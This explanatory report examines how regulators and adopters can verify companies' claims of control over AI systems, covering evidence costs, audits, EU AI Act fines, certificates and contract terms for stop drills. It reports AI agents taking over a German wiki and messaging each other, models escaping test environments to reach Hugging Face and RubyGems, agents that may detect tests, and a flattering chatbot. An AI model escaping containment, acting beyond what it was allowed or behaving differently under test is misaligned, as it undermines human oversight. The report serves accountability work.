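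With the template on sale, any chance of a fine above about 13% is enough. But the inspectors must be able to tell the companies apart, because honest companies gain nothing by applying if they are fined just as often. If the value of approval doubles to €200,000, the chance of a fine has to exceed 47%, so evidence that is convincing for a minor product may be worthless for a very profitable one.

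Faking is easier for some companies than for others, so a signal rarely separates those that can control their systems from those that can't perfectly. If six of the thirty companies that can't still find it worthwhile to apply, 70 of the 76 applicants, or 92%, have control. The inspectorate might accept that rate for a tool that sorts applications by date, but run its own tests on one that rejects people.

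A regulator that wrongly believes a claim of control may not find out for a long time. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, notes that most signalling and screening models assume that differences between workers are not evident at the time of hiring, or even soon after. Similarly, a missing stop function can go unnoticed for years, until somebody needs it.

### What each kind of evidence would cost to fake

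Regulators receive six main kinds of evidence about control.

| Evidence | What a company without control would need to fake it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | A signature | The authority, usually only after the system is on sale |
| Technical file | Plausible documents and invented test results | Inspectors who ask for the raw logs and repeat a test |
| Outside audit | A lenient auditor, or a demonstration rehearsed for the visit | The authority, if it retests some of the systems that the auditor passed |
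| Safety framework | Promises vague enough to fit whatever the company does | Employees, the authority and watchdog groups |
| Incident reports | Silence, or a mild account of what happened | The people affected, and researchers who find traces |
| Access for the regulator's own tests | A special version of the system for the tests | The authority's testers, if they can also test systems already in use |

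Self-assessment was a known weakness before the AI Act became law. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) examined the Commission's proposal and called for stronger safeguards where providers check themselves, and for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. Under vague criteria, a company can sincerely declare its oversight "effective" because nobody has defined how fast it must be able to stop a system.

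Technical files are becoming weaker evidence of control because AI can write them. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for human oversight, Bauer (2026) argues that generative AI drives the cost of a persuasive expert document towards zero. A system's output also does not show whether its overseers can intervene, and their ability to do so declines when the system works well. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but neither fact is a good indication that she can intervene.

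The inspectorate can still ask for records that are hard for a company to forge alone. If a company reports that it halted its system at 14:03, an employer's mail server should show that the rejection emails stopped at about that time. The company would need the employer's help to fake that record.

#### Does an outside audit help?

An outside auditor has reason to be lenient when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a company pays its auditor €30,000 a year and would stay for five years after a good result but leave after a bad one. Failing the company would then cost the auditor €150,000. If the auditor passes a company that can't control its AI systems and someone exposes this, the auditor loses €400,000 in damages and other clients. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss from passing the company is €80,000, which is less than the €150,000 lost by failing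 it. The auditor is financially better off being lenient as long as the chance of exposure is below 37.5%. If the inspectorate assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on all applicants, they wouldn't lose clients by being strict.

There is some evidence that outsiders find problems. For example, reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case noticed that it did not adequately specify what human overseers would do. But such examples do not show how many problems reviewers miss, or whether their findings make systems safer. Controlled evidence is scarce throughout this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies, only two of which ran controlled experiments.

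*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) points out that "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. An auditor may have only read the manual, or may have planted faults and timed the response. A regulator should therefore ask what the auditor did, who paid for the audit and whether the company could choose which results to submit.

#### Frameworks and incident reports

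Outsiders can hold a company to its published safety framework only if the wording is clear. In February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". A framework that permits both readings is weak evidence of control, whichever reading is correct. A company could instead promise a measurable result, such as halting any job within two minutes of an alarm.

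A company's report of its own incident is credible evidence that something went wrong, because admitting a failure harms the company and it has little reason to invent one. The company may still play the incident down. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because a company that stays silent avoids that harm until someone else discovers the incident.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, publishing about 18,000 posts and leaving messages for each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission's spokesperson would not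 say when OpenAI had filed its report.

#### Letting the regulator test

Access for testing is the hardest of the six to fake, because a company without a working stop would have to build one or deceive the testers. The inspectorate could plant a fault without warning and time the response. It should run this test on systems that employers are already using, since a company can prepare a special version for a laboratory. If the system is an advanced agent, the testers also have to allow for the model detecting the test.

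An offer of access is a signal, but its value depends on what the regulator may do with that access. In May 2026, OpenAI was offering the Commission access while Anthropic was still in talks, according to a news-agency story carried by the American radio station KFGO. OpenAI presented its plan as a way to share tools for cyber defence. That kind of access would not let the Commission check whether OpenAI can stop its own research models.

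Companies can also ask for supervised tests. Every EU member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, where a provider can test a system together with the authorities before selling it. Participation is voluntary, so a company can submit only its best system. Buscemi and colleagues have built software to run such tests and keep records that an authority can rely on. In an early pilot that used only some of its functions, the software contributed to an official report.

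### What a false answer can cost

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that gives a national authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. A provider that breaches its main duties, which include making effective oversight possible, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 101 applies this higher limit to developers of general-purpose models, including when they mislead the Commission in reply to a request.

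These limits may be too low to deter faking. A small applicant with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €200,000 for a misleading reply. With the template on sale and approval worth €100,000, the chance of such a fine would have to exceed 20%. If approval were worth €200,000, the chance would have to exceed 70%, which no inspectorate is likely to achieve. The authority would then have to rely on the higher fine for the missing control itself, or on taking the system off the market.

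For a large developer, 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A company that expects to earn more than that by releasing a model early may consider the risk worth taking. California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

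The AI Act's specific fines for misleading information apply to replies, so a regulator gains something by asking. A specific question such as "How long did each of your last sixty stops take?" puts a company at greater risk of a fine than an invitation to describe its approach to oversight.

#### Promising to pay

A company can also raise the cost of a false claim itself, by promising to pay if its control fails. Bauer argues that such a pledge can remain informative after documents have stopped being so. It has to be large enough to make up for failures that the customer cannot prove:

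pledge ≥ loss ÷ chance of proving the failure

If a failure costs an employer €100,000 and the employer can prove half of all failures, the company's pledge must be at least €200,000. The company must be able to pay that much, and a court must be willing to enforce it. If courts enforce no more than one and a half times the loss, the employer can count on only €150,000, which is too little. The employer may prove fewer failures if it checks the system's output with the same underlying AI model, because the two may make the same mistakes. If it can prove only 40% of failures, the pledge must rise to €250,000.

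Insurance can help a small company afford its pledge, but Bauer notes that cover from an insurer that does not monitor the company carries no information. Some insurers began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Bauer's model is a theoretical argument with calibrated figures, and he knows of no court that has accepted the legal interest that the larger pledges would depend on. He discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy. A regulator can still use his central point by asking whether a company will put its own money behind its claim.

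### The first test of the EU's powers

The European Commission now has to decide how far to believe Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers. Both companies told the Commission about their models' break-ins at outside organisations before telling the public, as Commission officials confirmed in a news-agency report by Foo (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). These requests are the Commission's first of this kind and cover security, external evaluation and monitoring.

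On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether an exercise that reached real systems by accident counts as real-world testing. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

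The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, examines several ways the Act could cover models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research reads the scientific exemption narrowly, as covering models whose sole purpose is research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act is built around products that enter a market.

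The exemption looks weakest for a model that customers already use. Its developer must assess the risk of losing control of it, and an escape during a test is evidence about whether that assessment was good enough. The Commission could fine the developer for a poor assessment without regulating the test. People familiar with the plans described a similar argument to Bloomberg. The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, because an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

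If the exemption covers everything that happens in testing, the AI Office will depend on what developers choose to disclose about containment. Outside scrutiny would then be weakest for the newest models, at the stage when developers know least about them.

The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but even a clear win might have little effect. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggests checking whether developers keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident.

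### Do claims of oversight protect anyone?

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI systems sound safe without showing that anyone's intervention has an effect. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends commands back. But people also use "in the loop" for someone who only receives information. A recruiter who gets a copy of every rejection email is in the loop in that sense, but cannot stop any of them.

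A company can benefit legally from claiming that a human is in control. Some rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may have fewer duties if it names a human reviewer.

*Humanwashing* contains no new data. Its argument relies mainly on evidence from Green and from Vaccaro and colleagues, who showed that people often supervise AI badly. Their work does not establish how many companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to mislead. Wilson and colleagues plan surveys and fieldwork to learn what the people "in the loop" actually do.

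A regulator that is told a system has a "human in the loop", but is given no figures, should ask how many outputs the reviewer changed before they took effect and how many planted errors she caught. It needs these figures even if the phrase is used precisely, as in Baum and Laux's definition, where the process cannot produce a decision without the person. The same is true where the law gives providers less incentive to make the claim. The EU's draft guidelines, for example, do not let a provider escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer.

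A related criticism is that companies create the documents and job titles a law requires while their engineers carry on as before. The evidence on this is mixed. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, that responsible AI work had become more professional, and that companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lacked training, organisational support, and tools that suited their work.

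These findings contradict the claim that nothing changes, but they do not show whether anyone became better at stopping a system. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, in which employees may describe their work too favourably or too bleakly. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has an interest in how regulators see the industry.

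Deng and colleagues recommend rules that put substantive accountability before procedural compliance. They also want policymakers to make use of how companies start preparing when they expect a law. If the inspectorate announced now that, from 2028, it would measure how long companies take to stop a system, companies could spend the time until then getting faster. If it announced only that it would read documents, they would have more reason to buy the template.

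### Could more regulation mean less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests that regulation can reduce a company's control of its AI systems. It describes four mechanisms. Companies divide authority among compliance, legal, risk and technical departments. They set up committees that look responsible but cannot intervene. They come to depend on outside suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect or change. Finally, they develop what Frimpong calls "authority paralysis".

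Suppose an engineer at one of the hiring companies could once halt the system in five minutes. After a new law, the company requires her to get approval from the compliance, legal and data protection departments first, and each takes 20 minutes. The company now has more governance, but halting the system takes 65 minutes.

Frimpong presents this as a theory, does not test it, and does not claim that it happens in every organisation. Some of the mechanisms may also have other causes. Companies rent AI models because this is cheaper than building their own, and would probably do so without any regulation. Not every rule divides authority, either. The AI Act requires adopters to give their overseers the necessary authority, and a company that makes its overseer wait for three departments would struggle to show that it has done so.

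The hypothesis is still worth testing, because regulators could unintentionally reward the wrong things. The AI Act may provide a comparison, because from December 2027 its duties will cover new hiring systems but not designs already on the market, unless these change significantly. Researchers could measure how long it takes to stop systems in both groups, ideally within the same company and for systems of similar age. It would support Frimpong if the regulated systems took longer to stop, and count against him, at least for this law, if they were faster.

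In the meantime, the inspectorate can ask how many people must agree before someone stops the system, and compare the answer with what happens in a drill.

### How much should a company disclose?

A company can have good reasons for secrecy. For example, if a hiring company publishes the exact pattern that triggers its alarm, a dishonest applicant can stay just below the threshold. But secrecy also protects companies that have no evidence of control.

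When disclosure is easy and the regulator can verify it, a company's silence becomes suspicious. Suppose four companies need 5, 10, 20 and 60 minutes to stop their systems. If none discloses its time, the inspectorate can only assume that each needs the average, about 24 minutes. The fastest company gains by disclosing, which raises the average for the other three to 30 minutes. The company that needs 10 minutes then gains by disclosing too, and so does the one that needs 20. The inspectorate can then infer that the company that still hasn't disclosed is the slowest.

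This fails if a company can plausibly blame its silence on security. The inspectorate can remove that excuse by accepting the information in confidence. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test log (a short code computed from the entries) and show the log itself only to inspectors. If anyone later altered an entry, the code would no longer match. Buscemi and colleagues' software uses a tamper-evident log of this kind for two of its components. A fingerprint cannot reveal drills the company never recorded, so the company should register each drill beforehand.

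Confidential disclosure excludes outsiders who might notice something the regulator missed. A watchdog group compared OpenAI's conduct with its published framework, and outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Companies should therefore publish their promises, stop times and past incidents, and disclose alarm thresholds and unrepaired weaknesses only to the regulator.

### When honest reports are punished

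Suppose a hiring company discovers that the stop control on its AI system failed for an hour. If it tells the inspectorate, the resulting inquiry will cost it €50,000. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being found out and fined €300,000, which averages €30,000, so silence is cheaper. The inspectorate can change this by halving the cost of an inquiry for companies that report promptly, or by doubling the chance of discovery, for example by protecting employees who come forward.

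Leniency needs limits, or a company could neglect its controls and confess after each failure. The inspectorate can reduce the penalty for a failure the company reported, but impose the full penalty if the company does not repair the fault. Article 99 of the AI Act allows for something like this, because authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company itself notified them of the infringement. Article 101, on general-purpose models, is less explicit about self-reporting.

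A regulator that compares companies by how many incidents they report can also punish honesty unintentionally. If two companies each have ten failures a year, and one detects and reports eight while the other detects and reports one, the more careful company looks worse. The regulator should ask both companies how they searched for failures, and plant a few faults to see how many each one finds.

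The Commission faces this problem with OpenAI, which told it about the break-in at Hugging Face before the public knew. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If OpenAI is fined heavily for the incident it disclosed but faces no consequences for the one it failed to report, other developers will have less reason to disclose incidents.

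## What should an adopter ask for before relying on a system?

An adopter should ask for a trial in which its own staff try to notice and stop faults, and for a contract that lets them do the same once the system is in use. Unlike a regulator, which has to decide whether a product is acceptable in general, an adopter has to know whether it can control the system in its own use. Documents from the supplier can show this only in part.

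For example, a public university might want to buy an AI agent to process applications. The agent reads each applicant's school certificates, decides whether the grades meet the entry requirements, and immediately emails a rejection if they don't. It runs on the supplier's servers and handles 30 applications an hour, day and night. Some rejected applicants accept a place elsewhere the same day, so the university cannot count on correcting mistakes later.

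The supplier says it can stop the agent within two minutes. In a trial at the university, staff need three hours to notice a planted fault and another half hour to decide what to do. The agent processes 106 applications between the start of the fault and the halt, but only one of them during the two minutes it takes to stop the agent. The supplier's figure, like OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for a halt, covers only the last part of the response.

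The university should therefore run such a trial before it signs anything. It can use last year's applications, send the emails to a test address, and choose the faults without telling the supplier.

### How much do suppliers disclose?

Suppliers of AI agents publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Agents for business workflows, the kind the university wants, had the most gaps, with 66% of these entries empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat-based agents.

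Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others act autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the agents of the automation company n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If the university also used an agent to answer questions about student visas, stopping the faulty agent this way could leave students with visa questions without help.

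Evidence from tests was even harder to find. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a report on a system's abilities, risks and tests. Other suppliers may offer the underlying model's card instead, but the model's developer cannot have tested the model with the university's tools, permissions and instructions. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who rely on such documents risk being falsely reassured.

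An empty entry does not prove that a supplier has no stop or has never tested one. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They also left out agents built for a single field, such as admissions. This edition is still the latest on the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), and many of the products have probably changed since. The university therefore has to ask its own supplier, which may share more with a customer than it publishes.

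### What the supplier's documents cover

The instructions for use are the most practical of these documents. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template that public bodies can attach to a purchase, lists what they should cover, including the system's accuracy, known risks, planned changes and oversight measures, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The list does not include how long it takes to stop the system, so the university has to request that figure separately.

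A system can score well in testing and still have a fault that matters to a particular adopter. Suppose the supplier tested its agent on 1,000 applications and reports 98% accuracy. The 20 errors could be all the applications from Germany, where 1 is the best grade, if the agent read those grades backwards. A university that recruits heavily in Germany needs the results broken down by country. It should also ask which version the supplier tested, and when.

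Certificates add an outsider's judgement, but often of the supplier rather than the product. Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 targets this management system and not an agent's behaviour. A supplier can therefore follow every certified procedure and still sell a product that takes six hours to stop, as is also the case with the European quality management standard EN 18286.

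SOC 2, a report that many American software suppliers offer, covers a company's general controls as a service provider. It does not deal with risks specific to agents either.

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, comes closer to what the university needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, lists fail-safes under safety and human oversight of the agent's actions under accountability. AIUC retests certified agents every three months between annual audits, which is useful for products that change often.

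However, the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products to certify and with which tools. The supplier also chooses the auditor. BSI, the British standards body, sells part of the audit, which its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, describes as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC does the technical testing. It also wrote the scheme, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies whose clients paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He still considers the audit report useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls, provided the buyer checks which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covers.

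### What insurance adds

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because their insurance business loses money if a certified agent causes damage. In Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist of AIUC presented insurance as a third way to encourage responsible development, alongside regulation and voluntary commitments. He also predicted a $500 billion market for it, in which his company would have an interest.

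The argument is reasonable only up to the policy's limit. If the insurer pays at most €1 million and an agent could cause losses of €10 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the last €9 million.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with Kvist, reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements made up by AI models). Both accounts seem to rely on the companies' own claims. An applicant who loses a university place because nobody could stop the agent may have suffered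 neither kind of loss. Insurance also pays after the harm, so it cannot replace a way to stop the agent.

The university could put these questions to its supplier:

| What the supplier offers | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Which of our staff can stop the system, from where, and how long does it take? |
| System card | Does it cover this agent with these tools, or only the underlying model? |
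| Test results | How many attempts to stop the system failed, and under what load? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | May we see the latest stop test that your procedures required for this product? |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Is our version the certified one, and what did the latest quarterly test find? |
| Insurance | Does it cover our losses or only yours, up to what amount, and what does it exclude? |

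### Do certificates lead people to better systems?

Experiments give little reason to expect certificates to guide buyers reliably to controllable products, so an adopter has little basis for letting a certificate replace any of these questions. Their results conflict on whether certificates change trust at all, and most of the experiments measured what people said or intended, not what they did.

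*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result, from three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. Some participants saw a fictional system, such as a recruitment tool called MyJob, with a label certifying it as trustworthy AI. A simple label raised their intention to use the system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by 2.2 in the second. In the third, which used a broad British sample, a more detailed label raised it by about half a point.

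In the second experiment, participants also trusted the system more with the label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI than with the other label, although they could not check whether the system met any of them. In the third experiment, the label worked about as well for the recruitment tool as for one that recommends music. Seeing a label on one system also reduced people's trust in another system without one, so a good supplier might lose customers just because it has no certificate.

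Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found no such increase in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group learned nothing about the quality of their AI adviser and entrusted it with €51,673 on average. A second group, whose AI adviser had a certificate from a well-known German testing organisation, invested an average of €54,454. A third group learned of a mathematical proof that their AI adviser worked correctly, and invested €56,020. Neither these differences nor the differences in trust were statistically significant, but the proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better. A fourth group had a human adviser and invested €59,696, significantly more than the AI groups combined.

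The issuer's reputation may explain part of the disagreement. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system but increased it among people who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted seals for verification but understood those seals least.

Even a warning label that changes people's opinion of a system may not change how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. An adopter therefore cannot assume that staff who express doubts about a system will check it more carefully.

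In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) used a simulated market to test whether people's trust in AI systems follows the systems' quality. In each of several rounds, participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. When they could see each system's accuracy, they chose much better, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

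Telling participants everything did not solve the problem. When they also saw the quality of each system's data, they avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. On average, they lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. A few relevant figures may therefore help an adopter more than a badge or a long file. For controllability, the most relevant figure is the measured time it takes to stop the system.

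None of these five studies observed an organisation buying a real product or measured whether anyone could stop the systems, so they cannot show whether certified products are easier to control. The university should treat a certificate as a reason to ask for the test report behind it. Knowing about the certificate might make supervisors less careful, so the university should tell them about it before testing how many planted errors they catch.

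### What to put in the contract

A successful trial shows that the university can control the version it tried. The contract has to preserve that control when the supplier changes the product or when it and the university disagree.

The European Commission's model clauses are a good starting point. They are a working document, not an official Commission position, and Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. Private companies can also borrow from the clauses, and an opinion piece, IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, claims they are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts.

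The table compares the high-risk version with what the university would need for its agent.

| Term | EU model clauses | What the university should add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The supplier updates the documentation at least with every substantial modification | Thirty days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or tools, and the option to keep the old version until staff have retested |
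| Logs | The system records events automatically; real-time access is optional | Real-time access, with the time of every decision, stop command and halt |
| Testing | The supplier tests in the buyer's environment on request; the buyer may audit once a year or after a substantial modification | The right to plant faults and hold unannounced stop drills at any time |
| Suspension | The system has a stop button or similar procedure; the clauses give no express right to suspend use | The right to suspend at any hour, without giving reasons and without breaching the contract |
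| Fallback | None | A copy of all pending applications every night, in a form that staff can process by hand |
| Leaving | The supplier hands over its logs at the end, and data sets on request, with some exceptions | A rehearsed handover, and continued service until the end of the admissions season if the supplier withdraws the product |

The term on changes needs the most attention. The clauses define a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance with them, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If the supplier makes a planned switch to a newer underlying model, the university may have no right to a warning, even though the results of its old trial no longer describe the product.

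The supplier may be unable to promise thirty days' notice if it rents the model from another company. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The university should ask what notice the supplier itself receives. It should also choose a fallback that does not need the same model, since one outage could disable both systems.

The clauses give the buyer some leverage. If an audit finds a breach, the supplier must repair it within a reasonable period set by the buyer and cannot charge for its work on the audit. The buyer may also publish the conclusions. But an audit, a report and a repair period take weeks, so this procedure doesn't help a buyer who has to stop an agent the same day. The supplier must also correct faults immediately, but only once it considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not comply.

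The clauses are only an attachment to the main contract, which may already contain a right to suspend. If it doesn't, the university can add one to the annex on human oversight, which the European Commission left blank for the parties to fill in. A useful entry would be "The supplier halts all outgoing decisions within ten minutes of a call from any person on the attached list, at any hour." The university could test this promise in a drill, which it couldn't do with a promise of "effective oversight", the wording that the clauses take from the AI Act.

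In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised this kind of borrowing in an earlier version of the clauses, calling it a "conveyor belt" that carries the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts. The criticism also applies to the current version on stopping a system, because neither the Act nor the clauses set a time limit for a halt.

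### When the adopter must stop a system that only the supplier can stop

A contract can give the university the right to stop its agent even when only the supplier has the means to do so. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

Suppose that at 17:30 on a Friday, an admissions officer at the university notices that the agent reads the German grading scale in reverse. As the adopter of a high-risk system, the university would be legally required to suspend its use, because the fault could violate applicants' rights. The officer opens her console and stops new applications from reaching the agent.

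But 600 applications are already waiting on the supplier's servers, where her console has no effect. The agent continues at 30 an hour and finishes the queue at 13:30 on Saturday. If one in five applicants has German grades, it will decide 120 more cases with the fault. The university has the duty to stop the agent, but the supplier holds the control point, and its support desk is closed until Monday.

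If the AI Act's high-risk requirements applied to the product, the supplier would probably have breached its own duties, because a stop that leaves the agent sending rejections does not bring it to a safe state. The university might win compensation later, but the applicants would still have received their rejections. The indemnity in the model clauses might not help either, because it covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, and does not mention a failure to stop.

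An emergency telephone line would reduce the damage. If the supplier took an hour to answer the call and halt the agent, 30 more decisions would go out, about six of them on German grades. It would be better to make the agent send its emails through the university's own mail server, where the officer could block them within a minute without anyone's help. The agent might keep deciding applications all weekend, but applicants would not receive the decisions.

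The university would have to check that the agent cannot reach applicants another way, such as through a web page where they can look up their result. It should then test the block when the queue is full and the supplier's support desk is closed, because a test on a weekday morning would not reveal this problem.

A small adopter may lack the bargaining power to change the supplier's contract or software, but it can still limit what it lets the system do. The university could use the agent only to sort applications, and have its own staff send every rejection. This would save less work, but the university would no longer need the supplier to stop a wrongful rejection.
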